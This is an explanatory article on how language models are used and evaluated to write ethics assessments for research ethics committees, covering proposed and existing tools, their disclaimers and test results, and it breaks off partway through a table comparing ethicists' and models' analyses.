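# AI-written ethics assessments in research review: stated limitations and human responsibility

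## What does an ethics committee decide, and what is an AI-written ethics assessment?

An ethics committee is the body that must approve research on human participants before it starts. Its legal name in the United States is institutional review board (IRB), and much of the world calls it a research ethics committee (REC). Researchers send the committee a protocol, which sets out what a study will do, to whom, and with what safeguards. The committee then issues a determination, its official decision on the study. An AI-written ethics assessment is a text that identifies and weighs the ethical issues in a protocol, written by a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers can request one before they apply, and a committee or its staff can request one during review.

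Ethics committees grew out of abuses in research. In 1947 the judges who tried Nazi doctors at Nuremberg for experiments on prisoners wrote a code that put voluntary consent first. In the Tuskegee study, the US Public Health Service followed about 400 Black men with syphilis in Alabama from 1932 to 1972 and withheld treatment, even after penicillin had become the standard cure. Congress responded with the National Research Act of 1974. The act set up a commission, whose 1979 Belmont Report rests on respect for persons, beneficence (doing good and avoiding harm) and justice. Committees review a study before it starts because nobody can undo an injury or a breach of confidence afterwards.

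### What committees weigh and what they can decide

The main US rules, known as the Common Rule, cover research that a federal agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates. The online text, eCFR's *Protection of Human Subjects*, lists what a committee must find before it may approve a study. Risks to participants must be as low as sound design allows, and reasonable in relation to the expected benefits and the importance of the knowledge the study may produce. The selection of participants must be fair. Researchers must seek informed consent to the extent the rules require, and protect privacy and the confidentiality of data. If some participants are vulnerable to pressure, such as children, prisoners or people with impaired decision-making capacity, the study needs additional safeguards. When weighing risks against benefits, committees should not consider the possible long-range effects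 of applying that knowledge, such as effects on public policy.

Words like "reasonable" and "equitable" have no set threshold, so members have to use their judgment. A US committee has at least five members, including someone whose main concerns are scientific, someone whose main concerns are not, and someone with no other tie to the institution. They can approve a study, require changes before approving it, or reject it. If they reject it, they must give written reasons and let the investigator respond. They can later suspend or end approval if participants suffer unexpected serious harm.

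Other countries use different words for much the same outcomes. In England, a committee gives a favourable opinion, an unfavourable opinion or, most often, a provisional opinion with a list of changes (Trace and Kolstoe, 2017, *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review*). The Health Research Authority oversees 67 of these committees. Each has up to eighteen members and meets once a month for four hours to consider about six studies, or about 40 minutes per study.

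The Common Rule has three levels of scrutiny. Research at the lowest level is exempt from most of the rules. Exempt research includes anonymous surveys, studies of ordinary teaching practice, food taste tests, and short, harmless experiments in which adults play an online game or solve puzzles in noisy conditions. Some exemptions depend on a limited review, in which the committee usually checks only that the study protects privacy and confidentiality.

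Expedited review is for studies of minimal risk, meaning that the likely harm or discomfort is no greater than in daily life or a routine medical examination. The study must also fit a category on a list that HHS, the US health department, publishes. One category, which Oregon State University's *Expedited Review* reproduces, covers blood samples from healthy, non-pregnant adults who weigh at least 110 pounds, up to 550 ml in eight weeks and no more than twice a week. The chair or one or more experienced members can carry out the review without the rest of the committee. They apply the ordinary approval criteria and have all the committee's powers, except that they cannot disapprove a study. Disapproval requires full review, where a majority of the committee's members must be present and a study passes if most of those present vote for it.

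### The complaints that make AI attractive

Researchers complain that ethics review is slow. Among academic members of AAHRPP, a body that accredits research protection programmes, the median time from a complete submission to approval in 2021 was 43.5 days for full review, 22 for expedited review and 12 for an exemption (AAHRPP, 2022). AAHRPP's medians for 2022, quoted in an Indiana University quarterly report, were 42, 18 and 10 days. Some institutions are much slower. At Mount Sinai's medical school in New York, the mean time to approval rose from 59 days in 2023 to 77 in 2024 for full review, and from 50 to 73 for expedited review, according to the school's *ISMMS 2024 Annual Dashboard Report*. Its median expedited review in 2024 took 62 days, three days longer than its median full review.

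Studies with many sites can wait even longer, because each site's committee may want to review the same protocol. *IRB challenges in multisite studies*, a paper about research on ageing in Ireland, cites an estimate of six to eight months' delay for one national study. *Ethics review of multi-centre trials in India* reports that only 21% of the researchers and 31% of the committee members asked wanted to keep separate review at every site. In the United States, most multi-site studies under the Common Rule have had to rely on a single committee for their American sites since January 2020.

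Thin staffing partly explains the delays. The median academic institution in AAHRPP's figures had 9.5 staff for its committees, or about 181 active studies per staff member, and in institutions with more than 4,000 studies the figure was 262. In *Chat-IRB?*, a proposal to build language models for individual committees, Porsdam Mann, Seah and colleagues (2025) blame decisions that left review offices without enough dedicated funding. Seah told Kusterbeck (2025), in *Ethical Controversy Over Researchers — and Soon, IRBs — Using AI Tools*, that some US offices are "an office of one". However, USC's *HRPP Five Year Analysis* (2024) shows that staff at the University of Southern California grew from 17 to 23 between 2019 and 2023, faster than protocol submissions, which rose from 1,473 to 1,661.

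Committees, in turn, complain about the applications. Porsdam Mann and colleagues write that in their experience many lack key details or documents, contradict themselves, or use technical jargon in material meant for participants, though they don't give a count. Some evidence suggests that much of the waiting can happen before a committee sees an application. Patel, Stevens and Puga (2013), in *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval*, followed one study of quality improvement through 14 sites. Local investigators took an average of 45 days to submit it, and the committees took 14 days to approve it. If that pattern is common, a tool that helps researchers prepare applications could save more time than one that helps committees read them.

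Some researchers have no ethics committee to review their work. *EthicAlly* (Grohmann, 2025) reports that Austrian law regulates ethics review of biomedical research but not of social science. Journals and funders still ask social scientists for proof of review.

### Different verdicts on the same study

Committees also disagree with one another, starting with the level of review a study needs. In the study that Patel and colleagues followed, twelve committees used expedited review and two took it to a full meeting. *IRB differences hamper multicenter trials* describes a larger case, a study of hospital infections that enrolled 68 hospitals. It qualified for expedited review under federal criteria, but 14 hospitals treated it as exempt and 12 required full review.

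The final verdicts differ too. Trace and Kolstoe analysed the minutes of three exercises in which several English committees reviewed the same study. They sorted the points discussed into themes and called a theme a top theme if more than half the committees discussed it. Each committee's consistency score is the number of top themes it discussed divided by the total number of themes it discussed. A committee that discussed twenty themes, five of them top themes, would score 0.25.

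| Study under review | Committees | Opinions | Average consistency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese herbal medicine for recurrent urinary tract infections | 15 | 9 provisional, 6 unfavourable | 0.23 |
| Sleep boxes for newborns who share a bed with a parent | 20 | 15 provisional, 5 unfavourable | 0.35 |
| Feeding of premature babies around blood transfusions | 12 | 9 favourable, 3 unfavourable | 0.32 |

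In the herbal medicine exercise the committees discussed 130 themes, and only eight of these came up in more than half the committees. Most of the rest were administrative, such as the wording of information sheets, so the low score overstates how far the committees differed on serious matters. In that exercise and the one on sleep boxes, the committees also couldn't question the researchers, who might have settled some of their worries. In the transfusion trial the committees could question the researchers and still split on a matter of principle. The trial would have enrolled babies unless someone opted out, and all three committees that refused it held that opt-out consent was ethically invalid.

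National guidance does not always prevent inconsistent decisions. *Methodological challenges in European ethics approvals for a genetic epidemiology study* describes a study of the genetics of sepsis on which centres in three countries reached inconsistent decisions, even though two of those countries, Italy and Israel, had national guidance.

It is harder to say how much of this variation is a fault. *Institutional Review Board Assessment* treats some of it as expected, given the kind of problem committees have to resolve and their small size. Trace and Kolstoe also think some inconsistency is probably inevitable, and they leave open what level would be acceptable. A language model that gave every committee the same answer would remove the variation, but that agreement would not be evidence that the answer was right.

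By late 2025, these complaints had led to more proposals for using AI than actual use. Seah told Kusterbeck in November 2025 that committees were not yet using generative AI to support their reviews, although some were becoming more open to it. He expected commercial committees to adopt it first.

### How a language model writes an assessment

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next token, a short word or part of a word. It writes by repeating this prediction and adding each chosen token to the text. It has no separate set of research ethics rules unless someone supplies one.

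In Grohmann's prototype for social scientists, the user selects a field of research and a country and pastes in the proposal. The software adds a prompt, written instructions that the user does not see, and sends everything to a commercial model. After 30 to 60 seconds, the user receives a report that assesses the proposal against a list of principles, such as informed consent, confidentiality and conflict of interest, gives a risk score from 1 to 5 and suggests changes.

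Before the model writes an assessment, developers can have software search a collection of documents, such as a committee's policies and past decisions, and give the model the most relevant passages along with the protocol. This technique, called retrieval-augmented generation, lets the model draw on a current local policy that was not in its training data. The search relies on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent passages of text, so that passages with similar content get similar numbers.

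Fine-tuning happens before any particular protocol arrives. It trains an existing model further on specialised texts, which adjusts the model's internal settings and so affects everything it later writes. Porsdam Mann and colleagues propose fine-tuning in two stages, first on general regulations and research-ethics literature and then on one institution's own policies and past decisions, and combining this with retrieval. Grohmann objects that a committee with a bias, for instance against interview-based research, would pass that bias on to its model. Porsdam Mann and colleagues accept that old blind spots could carry over, and they call for audits to find them.

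Because the model produces likely text, it can write false statements as fluently as true ones. A hallucination is a fluent statement that is false or has no basis in the model's sources. For example, an assessment might cite a guideline that doesn't exist or describe a safeguard that the protocol lacks. Porsdam Mann and colleagues expect fine-tuning and retrieval to make hallucinations rarer, but they would still include a reminder in the output that the risk is never zero.

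A model usually chooses each token partly at random from several probable ones, so the same protocol and instructions can produce somewhat different reports from one run to the next. Developers can reduce this randomness through a setting called temperature. Grohmann points out that human reviewers vary too, but she thinks variation in the AI reports can still cause problems for documentation and audit where liability is at stake.

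A model's assessment of the original protocol alone also leaves out committees' later exchanges with researchers. In the transfusion trial, ten of the twelve English committees asked for written responses before they decided, and eight of those ten then gave a favourable opinion.

### Advice and decision

Unlike an assessment, which is advice, a committee's determination has legal effect. Under the Common Rule, approval is the committee's determination that it has reviewed the research and that the research may go ahead at the institution within the limits the committee sets. If a federal agency supports the study, the institution must normally certify the approval to the agency before the research can begin. Officials of the institution may stop a study that the committee has approved, but they may not approve one that the committee has not.

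An assessment has none of these effects, regardless of its quality or author. The closest human parallel in the US rules is an outside expert whom a committee invites to help review a subject its members do not know well. The expert may not vote. Porsdam Mann and colleagues would likewise leave difficult judgement calls and final determinations to people rather than to their proposed models. Grohmann limits her tool to an earlier stage, helping researchers before they submit.

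The distinction between an assessment and a determination is easiest to miss when incoming studies are sorted for review. Porsdam Mann and colleagues would let a model recommend whether a study is exempt or needs expedited or full review. The recommendation remains an assessment until someone with the authority to adopt it does so. But a staff member who accepts it without reading it has made a determination based only on the model's text, and if the study is wrongly exempted, a committee member might never see it.

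## Which tools write ethics assessments, and what do they say about their own limits?

Four groups might read an AI-written assessment: researchers before they apply, office staff when an application arrives, the committee member who prepares a review, and the whole committee during its discussion. Most tools that universities have announced are for researchers. Some review offices and commercial committees also report using AI in their own work, though they publish little about what it does. The tools' warnings usually state that the AI can be wrong or that it doesn't replace the committee, but none gives an error rate.

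### Chat-IRB, a design for every stage

Porsdam Mann and colleagues have proposed Chat-IRB, a system that would serve all four groups. Researchers could use it to check a draft for missing information, jargon and confusing passages. Office staff could run a similar check on incoming applications. The model would also recommend a level of review for each application and flag possible breaches of law or policy, so staff could decide what to read first.

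The model would write a preliminary report for the member who prepares a review, summarising the study's aims and methods, listing relevant guidelines and past decisions, and giving a tentative view of the risks and benefits. In the meeting, members could ask for more analysis of a particular issue. The model would also compare their proposed decision with their earlier ones and flag any conflict, so they could justify the difference or reconsider.

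Joel Seah, who developed the proposal with Porsdam Mann and colleagues, said in an interview that the proposed uses of the model range from mundane ones, such as summarising applications, to ones that inform the committee's ethical judgement and so can affect whether it approves a study. In the second kind, he said, people could have anything from a substantial part in the deliberation to almost none.

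Building the system would take six steps:

1. Collect the committee's past protocols, consent forms, decision letters and minutes, along with its policies, the relevant laws and research-ethics literature. Check this material for bias and confidential information.
2. Choose an existing language model. A small open-source model can run on the institution's own servers, which gives the institution more control over sensitive documents.
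3. Fine-tune the model in two stages, general and then local.
4. Add retrieval from a collection of policies and past decisions.
5. Test the model before anyone relies on it. Evaluators would score it on set tasks, ask staff, members and lawyers to judge its output, and compare its reasoning with past committee decisions on similar cases.
6. Audit the model after launch by comparing its recommendations with the committee's final decisions, and use the differences to train it further.

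The last two steps rely heavily on the committee's own decisions as the standard. Since committees often disagree about the same study, a model could match its own committee closely and still repeat that committee's mistakes. The audit in step 6 is also weakened because the committee will have read the model's output before deciding. If members accept that output too readily, their decisions will rarely differ from it, and their deference will look like good performance by the model. Asking some members to decide without seeing the output would give a fairer comparison.

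Porsdam Mann and colleagues worry that committee staff and members will defer to output that looks logical and authoritative, and that their own critical thinking will weaken over time. They recommend training people to question the output, setting rules for when human judgement takes precedence, and telling researchers and the public that the committee uses AI. They also want the output to include a reminder that mentions hallucinations and tells users it is no substitute for human judgement. That reminder would be equally true of every report, so it couldn't help a member decide which parts of a particular report to check.

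They expect the system's usefulness to vary with the type of research. The risks of a biomedical study are often measurable, like the known side effects of a drug. Social research has more subjective risks, such as damage to a participant's reputation, and committees will probably judge these differently from one another. A model might therefore make one committee more consistent over time without making different committees agree.

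Chat-IRB is still a proposal, and Porsdam Mann and colleagues call for pilot studies. In his interview, Seah indicated that committees do not yet have validated tools built for ethics review.

### EthicAlly, a prototype for social scientists

Grohmann has built a prototype, EthicAlly, that covers only the social sciences and humanities. It runs on Claude Sonnet 4, an AI model from Anthropic. Before submitting a proposal, users must tick a box to confirm that they have removed any information that identifies participants. The prompt tells the model to decline clinical research, mainly because unqualified advice on it could cause legal trouble in Austria.

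Grohmann asked Claude to write EthicAlly's prompt because she thought the model was best placed to judge what information it would need. She contrasts this prompt with earlier researchers' simpler ones, which told a model to imagine it was a committee member and answer questions about a case. But those researchers used older models, and Grohmann credits EthicAlly's better performance to both newer technology and design, so the comparison can't show how much the prompt contributed.

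Under the original prompt, the report opens with a disclaimer and a short summary. The model then checks the proposal against the Belmont principles, professional guidelines and data protection law. It sorts the problems into high-priority, moderate and minor, and suggests a remedy for each. It gives a risk score with two or three reasons, and ends with comments on any consent forms or interview guides the researcher supplied.

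Grohmann later added the Nuremberg Code and an instruction to consider the study's social and political context. She also gave the model six essential principles, which every proposal must satisfy, and six that apply where relevant. The essential principles cover informed consent, confidentiality, conflicts of interest, social justice, respect for participants, and the duty to do good and avoid harm. The others include cultural sensitivity, reflexivity (researchers' attention to their own influence on the study), and the choice between naming participants and keeping them anonymous. She added these so that the tool would not simply apply biomedical standards to social research.

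On the five-point scale, a 1 means minimal concerns that standard protections can handle. A 3 means significant issues that need careful attention, and a 5 means fundamental problems that may rule out approval without a substantial redesign. Grohmann calls this a risk score, but it largely measures how much a proposal needs to change, so a study can score 5 even if it is unlikely to cause serious harm.

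In one of her test cases, a surgeon who ran a ward planned to interview up to 20 of its patients about their recovery from joint replacement. He promised them that taking part would not affect their care. EthicAlly flagged the conflict of interest, since patients may find it hard to refuse the doctor treating them. It gave the study a 5 and called it "unapprovable in its current form". Yet its main recommendation was to have someone else recruit and interview the patients, which a committee could require as a condition of approval.

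### What EthicAlly's disclaimers leave out

EthicAlly has two disclaimers, one on its web page and one at the start of every report. The web page says the app is still under development and "can make mistakes", and tells users to seek advice from their own ethics committee. The report disclaimer says that an AI system generated the text for research and educational purposes and that the text "cannot replace human ethical oversight", committee approval or professional advice. It also says such reviews "may miss nuanced cultural, contextual, or novel ethical considerations that require human judgment".

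Other wording undermines these disclaimers. The button that produces the report is labelled "Generate Ethics Review". In the surgeon's case, the report's disclaimer defers to human review, but the text below it says the study cannot be approved, a verdict only a committee can give. Grohmann accepts that some users may still mistake a report for a real committee review or follow its suggestions uncritically.

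The report's disclaimer is also the same whatever the user submits. Claude drafted it as part of the prompt, which requires it at the start of every report. The prompt separately includes an instruction to acknowledge the limits of the analysis "when appropriate", but the surgeon's report does this only indirectly. At the end, it lists documents the researcher had not provided, including the consent form and the interview questions, as gaps in the application. Earlier, it describes the consent procedures as appropriate "on paper", and a reader who stopped at the score would not know that the model had not seen the consent form.

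Grohmann's paper describes the tool's limits in much more detail than either disclaimer. She writes that long, multi-site protocols may exceed the tool's text limit, and that its performance in languages other than English and German needs study. The tool relies largely on Western ideas of research ethics, and it tends to be cautious about vulnerable groups, which some reviewers might find too restrictive. A researcher could act on any of these points, for example by asking a local expert to check a study of a non-Western community.

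### How Grohmann tested it

Grohmann tested EthicAlly on 25 fictional proposals. ChatGPT wrote each one around an ethical problem she chose. Some contained simple oversights, such as failing to provide information in participants' languages. Others contained serious abuses, including scientific racism and disguised attempts at conversion therapy. For these, she told ChatGPT to hide the problem as a researcher trying to deceive a committee would.

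EthicAlly found the planted problem in every proposal except one, a scheme to give homeless people incentives to join the labour market. Grohmann saw the scheme as an attempt to make them conform to social norms, but EthicAlly at first treated it as benign, as she thinks many human reviewers would have. The tool also handled a proposal to interview undocumented migrants who were hiding from police, where the usual signed consent forms could have exposed them. It accepted spoken consent through interpreters and suggested checking several times that participants still agreed.

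EthicAlly found the planted problem in 24 of 25 proposals, which is a good result on an easy kind of test. Grohmann chose the problem each proposal was written around, then judged whether the tool had found it. She acknowledges that AI-written proposals may lack the errors and complexity of real ones. Her count also leaves out false alarms and any problems she had not planted. Even if the 25 had been a random sample of real proposals, one miss would be compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 20%. She did not compare the tool with human reviewers, though she plans to. In an informal trial, some research ethics professionals she knew tried a later version and liked it.

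### University tools for applicants

Appalachian State University in North Carolina released a tool through its ethics office and announced it in June 2025 in *Introducing the App State IRB AI Proofreading Tool*. Researchers upload a draft application, and an OpenAI model running on Microsoft's Azure service comments on inconsistencies, the clarity of their answers, and whether the study might be exempt.

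Appalachian State University's "proofreading tool" also comments on matters that an ethics committee weighs. In September 2025 the university said that the feedback, which takes 15 to 30 seconds, covers risk assessment, recruitment and potential conflicts. The university hopes to save time because more than 80% of the applications it receives each year need some kind of edit. Staff without technical training can change the tool's prompts through a web page, so they can easily correct a bad instruction, but earlier tests of the tool may no longer apply after the prompts are edited.

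The June notice says that the tool does not replace official review and that researchers need an official approval or exemption before they start. The September page describes the tool as "for drafting support only". Neither page mentions that the feedback could be wrong. If a researcher is wrongly told that a study looks exempt, the office could still catch the mistake, because the researcher has to apply anyway. But incorrect feedback that the recruitment plan looks fine may lead the researcher to leave a real problem in the application.

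Northeastern University gives researchers prompts to use with Claude instead of a dedicated tool. Its post *Leveraging AI for Easier IRB Submissions* (2025), by Erik Williams, contains four. Two draft text for consent forms and recruitment. A third checks whether a consent form would confuse a lay reader. The fourth produces something close to a full assessment. The researcher uploads every document in the application and asks Claude to review them against the regulations and Northeastern's own policies, and to flag anything that could cause trouble.

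Williams warns that the results will not always be accurate and that this pre-review prompt is "especially prone to hallucination". Among the warnings that come with these tools, only his identifies one task as less reliable than the others. He doesn't explain why or say how often it happens. One possible reason is that the prompt supplies the university's policies as web links, and if Claude fails to open one, it may produce a plausible policy from its general training. Williams also tells researchers that they are accountable for whatever they submit and should find a person with the right expertise if they can't assess a risk themselves.

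The University of Alabama at Birmingham (UAB) has put a checking tool called IRBY inside its application system. IRBY reads the application form and all its attachments before submission, and UAB says its purpose is to find incomplete sections and points that need clarification. An earlier version of UAB's list of AI tools marked IRBY as "coming soon", while the current version gives its location on the screen. In July 2026, UAB estimated that the new application system would launch on 24 August, so IRBY probably dates from 2026. UAB has also recruited volunteers to test a document review tool that looks for common problems in applications, according to its *Volunteers Needed for User Testing*.

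IRBY's entry in the list has no warning, although the tool itself may display one. The entry for a protocol-drafting program in the same list includes a warning that its output may be "incomplete, inaccurate, or missing context". The same could be true of a checking tool, and its errors may be harder to notice, because a researcher can see a bad paragraph in a draft but not a problem that the checker left out.

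A programme manager from UC San Francisco presented an early test of using AI in the university's ethics application system to improve first submissions at UC Tech (2025), the University of California's technology conference.

### Are committees using AI in their own reviews?

Seah told Kusterbeck in November 2025 that committees were not using generative AI to support their reviews. That was at odds with at least one office's practice by 1 December, when Williams wrote in his Northeastern post that his office used AI platforms like Claude every day to help draft feedback and other materials. He was describing the office's work, and nothing in the post suggests that committee members use AI to reach their decisions. But researchers learn from the feedback what they must change, so AI has some part in the review.

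Commercial committees make larger claims. In September 2025 Univo IRB, a company that reviews studies for a fee, announced that it had built AI into its review software. According to its press release, the AI flags complex or ambiguous issues for people to discuss and supports committee members in their ethical decisions. The company reports that early adopters cut average turnaround times by up to 60%, but it gives no baseline for that figure and no error rate for the flags. It also doesn't specify that the AI is generative, so the announcement may not contradict Seah. WCG, another commercial reviewer, has promoted its review software in an interview with Clinical Trials Arena, which describes the workflow as "AI-enabled", a term that could mean anything from a language model to automatic scheduling.

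These announcements fit Seah's prediction that commercial committees would move first. In *Ethicists flirt with AI to review human research*, Zhao (2025) reports critics' concern that such committees might put efficiency ahead of thoroughness. Without published error rates, outsiders can't tell whether faster reviews miss more problems.

Review boards are likely to use AI more widely at intake. Fukataki, Hayashi and colleagues at Hokkaido University in Japan tested whether two OpenAI models could extract a study's aims, design, risks and benefits from Japanese protocols and consent forms (*Developing artificial intelligence tools for institutional review board pre-review*, 2025). They want to build a tool that supports ethical evaluation, and they explicitly rule out using it to draft documents. Challace Pahlevan-Ibrekic, who directs regulatory affairs at the Feinstein Institutes for Medical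 Research in New York, told Kusterbeck that sorting applications by the level of review they need was a low-risk, high-reward use of AI. That view underrates the danger of wrongly exempting a study from review.

Regulators and accreditors have been slower to address committees' own use of AI. England's Health Research Authority (HRA) is preparing committees to review studies that involve AI. In its *Plan to enable safe, AI-powered innovation in health and social care research*, updated in May 2026, it also promises to clarify what it expects when researchers use AI to write protocols. The work scheduled up to 2028 does not include AI assistance for the committees' own reviews. In the United States, the accreditor AAHRPP has held a webinar on the subject. *New Paper Makes the Case for AI-Specific Guidance in Research Oversight*, from the commercial reviewer Advarra, describes an article by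 a group that includes an AAHRPP adviser and two Advarra executives. The group calls for guidelines on using AI to prepare or review applications.

### Comparing the warnings

A warning can give readers four kinds of information: that the output may be wrong, that it has no official authority, that the model lacked some document or fact, and how often the tool made mistakes in tests.

| Warning | Fallibility | Authority | Missing input | Measured error |
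|---|---|---|---|---|
| EthicAlly, web page | Yes: it can make mistakes | Partly: seek advice from your committee | No | No |
| EthicAlly, start of report | Yes: may miss cultural, contextual or novel issues | Yes: cannot replace committee approval | No, though the sample report later lists absent documents | No |
| Chat-IRB, proposed reminder | Yes: risk of hallucination is never zero | Yes: no substitute for human judgement | No | No |
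| Appalachian State University, June notice | No | Yes: official approval or exemption still required | No | No |
| Northeastern University, post with prompts | Yes: pre-review prompt especially prone to hallucination | Partly: people must assess risk and answer for what they submit | No | No |

Statements about authority, such as that a tool's feedback isn't official, are the easiest to write because they are true however good or bad the tool is. They matter most when the tool comes from the ethics office, since a researcher could mistake its feedback for the office's early opinion. Thomas Harter, who chairs a committee at a US health system, described a related problem to Kusterbeck. Researchers count on the committee to catch errors, he said, while the committee counts on researchers to have designed a sound study. An AI check before submission gives both sides one more thing to count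 on, and they can know that it isn't official without knowing what it failed to check.

It would often be easy to tell users what input was missing, because software can record which documents it received. Measured error is harder to report. Grohmann is the only one of these developers who has published a test result for her tool, and putting "24 out of 25" in EthicAlly's disclaimer could do more harm than good, because users might take it as the tool's accuracy on real proposals, which nobody has measured.

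## How do AI-written assessments compare with expert reviews?

The evidence so far suggests that language models can identify the ethical issues experts agree on, but miss some that only one expert notices. Several studies cover a single protocol or a handful of cases, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested. Models did best at finding facts stated plainly in a document, and worse when the document only implied the information or left it out. None of these studies shows that a model can judge whether research is acceptable, because reviewers have no agreed set of right answers to compare its judgement with.

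### Three tasks and two kinds of error

Reviewing a protocol involves three tasks. Extracting facts means finding what the documents state, such as how many people will take part or how long the researchers will keep the data. Checking against a rule means comparing those facts with a requirement, for example that the information sheet must tell people they can withdraw. Judging acceptability means deciding whether the study should go ahead as planned, including whether its risks are reasonable in relation to the expected benefits.

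An AI-written assessment usually combines reporting facts, checking requirements and giving ethical advice, and a model that does one well may do another badly. For example, a model assessing a study that would perform lumbar punctures on people with dementia could report the number of participants correctly and confirm that the consent form has every required element. It could still give poor advice on whether researchers should perform an invasive procedure on people who may not understand its purpose.

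An assessment can miss a real problem, or it can raise a false alarm, which is a point that isn't a real problem. The miss rate is the share of real problems in a set of protocols that the assessments miss. Suppose ten protocols contain 20 real problems, and a model's assessments raise 40 points, 15 of which are real problems. The model has missed five of the 20 problems, a miss rate of 25%, and raised 25 false alarms. A reader can dismiss the false alarms, though this takes time, but can't tell from the assessments that five problems were missed.

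Computer scientists usually report these results using two measures. Recall is the share of real problems that were found (75% here), and precision is the share of points raised that are real problems (37.5% here). Listing more concerns tends to increase recall and reduce precision.

### Extracting facts

The largest of these tests comes from the drug company Boehringer Ingelheim. *Large Language Model–Assisted Review of Clinical Trial Informed Consent for Data Reuse* (Amugongo, Schaller and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 that reads clinical trial consent forms and answers 21 questions about whether and how the company may reuse participants' data. Ethics committees read the same kind of document, though this task isn't ethics review. Company experts checked the tool's answers for 488 forms and found 89.6% correct, but it answered all 21 questions correctly for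 only 186 forms (38%).

The average also hides one very poor result. One question asked whether the form contained any other restriction on reusing the data:

| | Tool reported a restriction | Tool reported none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form contained a restriction | 10 | 98 | 108 |
| Form contained none | 43 | 337 | 380 |

The tool missed 98 of the 108 restrictions (91%), and 43 of its 53 warnings were false alarms. Its accuracy on this question was 71%, lower than the 78% it would have scored by always answering "none". Accuracy is a poor measure of whether a tool can find a problem that most documents don't have.

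Amugongo and colleagues explain that restrictions have no standard wording and that human reviewers find them hard to spot too. They also revised the tool's instructions three times during the test, so these totals combine results from weaker and stronger versions. Accuracy on this question rose from 48% with the original instructions to 84% with the final version, which they tested on 104 new forms.

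Nearly half of the tool's errors came on questions that the form did not address. Instead of reporting that, the tool concluded that the form allowed or prohibited the use. It quoted real passages but inferred more than they stated, so a genuine quotation beside an answer doesn't prove that the answer is right.

Results also varied by country. The tool answered every question correctly for 32 of 39 Polish forms but only 6 of 51 South Korean forms. A committee that reviews international trials would need results for the languages and forms it receives.

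Fukataki and colleagues ran a much smaller test, using the protocol and consent form for one mock cancer drug trial from a set that Japan's health ministry publishes for training reviewers. They gave GPT-4 and GPT-4o the same extraction tasks ten times each. GPT-4o extracted the study's aims and background fully correctly in eight of its ten runs, and GPT-4 did so in three. The other runs were partly correct. Both models got the design, risks and benefits right every time.

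The detailed instructions made part of the task easier by naming the exact sections that described the risks and benefits. The researchers also tried a simpler prompt, which told GPT-4o that it was a committee reviewer and asked for the benefits to participants. The model listed between three and eight benefits with this prompt, compared with the same two in every run with the detailed instructions. The added benefits included the protection of personal information, which researchers owe participants anyway. Counting such items as benefits would make the study look better than it was.

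Fukataki and colleagues rate both models' reproducibility as high, but they measured it by counting the runs that matched the protocol at least partly. They did not compare the runs with one another, so users can't tell from the rating how much results will vary between runs. One person did all the scoring, and the study included no comparison with human reviewers.

The models also handled PDFs badly if the layout was complicated or the text was stored as images, and they did better once the researchers converted the files to Word. They made small errors with drug names too, such as shortening "trastuzumab BS" to "trastuzumab". "BS" marks a biosimilar, a close copy of the original drug, so the shorter name refers to a different product.

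### Checking against a rule

Rule checking is easier to score than ethical judgement because reviewers can often agree on whether a document meets a written requirement. England's Health Research Authority sets standards for participant information sheets, which tell people what a study involves before they decide whether to join. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Quality Control in Research Ethics Review* tested three AI products on those standards, using six clinical trial applications and 32 standard questions, and two blinded reviewers assessed the answers.

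| Product | Answers rated "very good" | Mean processing time |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 77.6% | 7.2 minutes |
| ChatGPT-4o | 56.7% | 13.6 minutes |
| Microsoft Copilot | 45.2% | 23.3 minutes |

Claude also detected the most departures from the guidance and had the lowest hallucination rate. All three products have since changed, so its lead is of little use to a committee choosing one now. But with the same documents and questions, the share of "very good" answers ranged from under half to more than three quarters depending on the product, so a test of one product is weak evidence about another.

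In *Mirror*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2026) describe a more elaborate system, developed mainly at Fudan University in Shanghai. For expedited review, the system breaks regulations into separate rules and records when each rule applies, who must follow it, and what action it requires, permits or forbids. For each application, the software identifies the type of study and who has duties in it. It then keeps every rule that might apply, because the designers consider a missed rule worse than an unnecessary check. For each rule, the software selects five passages from the application, and a model assesses whether the study complies and gives its reasons.

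This design leaves a record that a person can check rule by rule, but the model will probably get a rule wrong if the crucial sentence is not in the five passages. Ding and colleagues found that when the software processed the regulations, it most often made mistakes in the conditions for applying a rule, so they have experts correct those conditions by hand.

Ding and colleagues tested rule checking on 100 real applications, which make a stronger test than invented ones. They removed identifying details, had experts mark the rules that each application broke, and measured both recall and precision. They gave every model the same rules and selected passages, so any difference between the models reflects how well they apply a rule to the evidence provided. A model working alone would also have to find the rule and the evidence.

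Ding and colleagues also tested what models know about research ethics, using 8,498 questions. Their own model is a small one that they fine-tuned on about 41,000 questions with worked answers. These are the results on the questions about regulation:

| Model | Answering directly | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, the small model before fine-tuning | 54% | 57% |
| The same model after fine-tuning | 66% | 63% |
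| GPT-4.1 | 62% | Not tested |
| DeepSeek-R1, a much larger general model | Not tested | 82% |

Fine-tuning clearly helped the small model, which is encouraging for Chat-IRB, but a large general model with no special training in research ethics did much better. An institution that chooses a small private model to protect confidential protocols may therefore be giving up accuracy. The scores are only a rough guide to reviewing ability, because another language model graded the open-ended answers, and a model can answer questions about a rule correctly but fail to flag a protocol that breaks it.

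Some ready-made tools cannot describe the basics of ethics review. *Guidelines needed for the use of AI in the preparation or review* cites a preliminary review by Kwon and colleagues of 42 ChatGPT-based applications meant to help researchers with ethics submissions. Only five could describe an ethics committee's role, the research it usually reviews and the standard consent requirements. Developers had trained only four specifically for this task, one of them on a single approved consent form.

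### Two ethicists and ten AI reports

An assessment also has to identify issues that no rule spells out. *Comparing Human and LLM Ethical Analyses* (Hey, Walsh and Mustafaraj, 2025) compares how two ethicists and two models analyzed the same research proposal. The proposal, about 1,700 words long, came from a research group led by one of the paper's authors. The group wanted to collect YouTube and TikTok videos about "Sephora kids", children who promote beauty products online, and study how the language in them had changed since 2020.

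One ethicist had more than ten years' experience in clinical trials, and the other was a philosophy professor who had served on ethics committees for more than five years. The free versions of GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which were available to any researcher, each wrote five reports from identical instructions. Two of the paper's authors then sorted the points in all twelve reports into 15 issues and recorded which reports included each one.

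| Issue | Ethicists (of 2) | GPT-4o reports (of 5) | Claude reports (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias in data collection | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Privacy | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Vulnerable participants | 2 | 5 | 5 |
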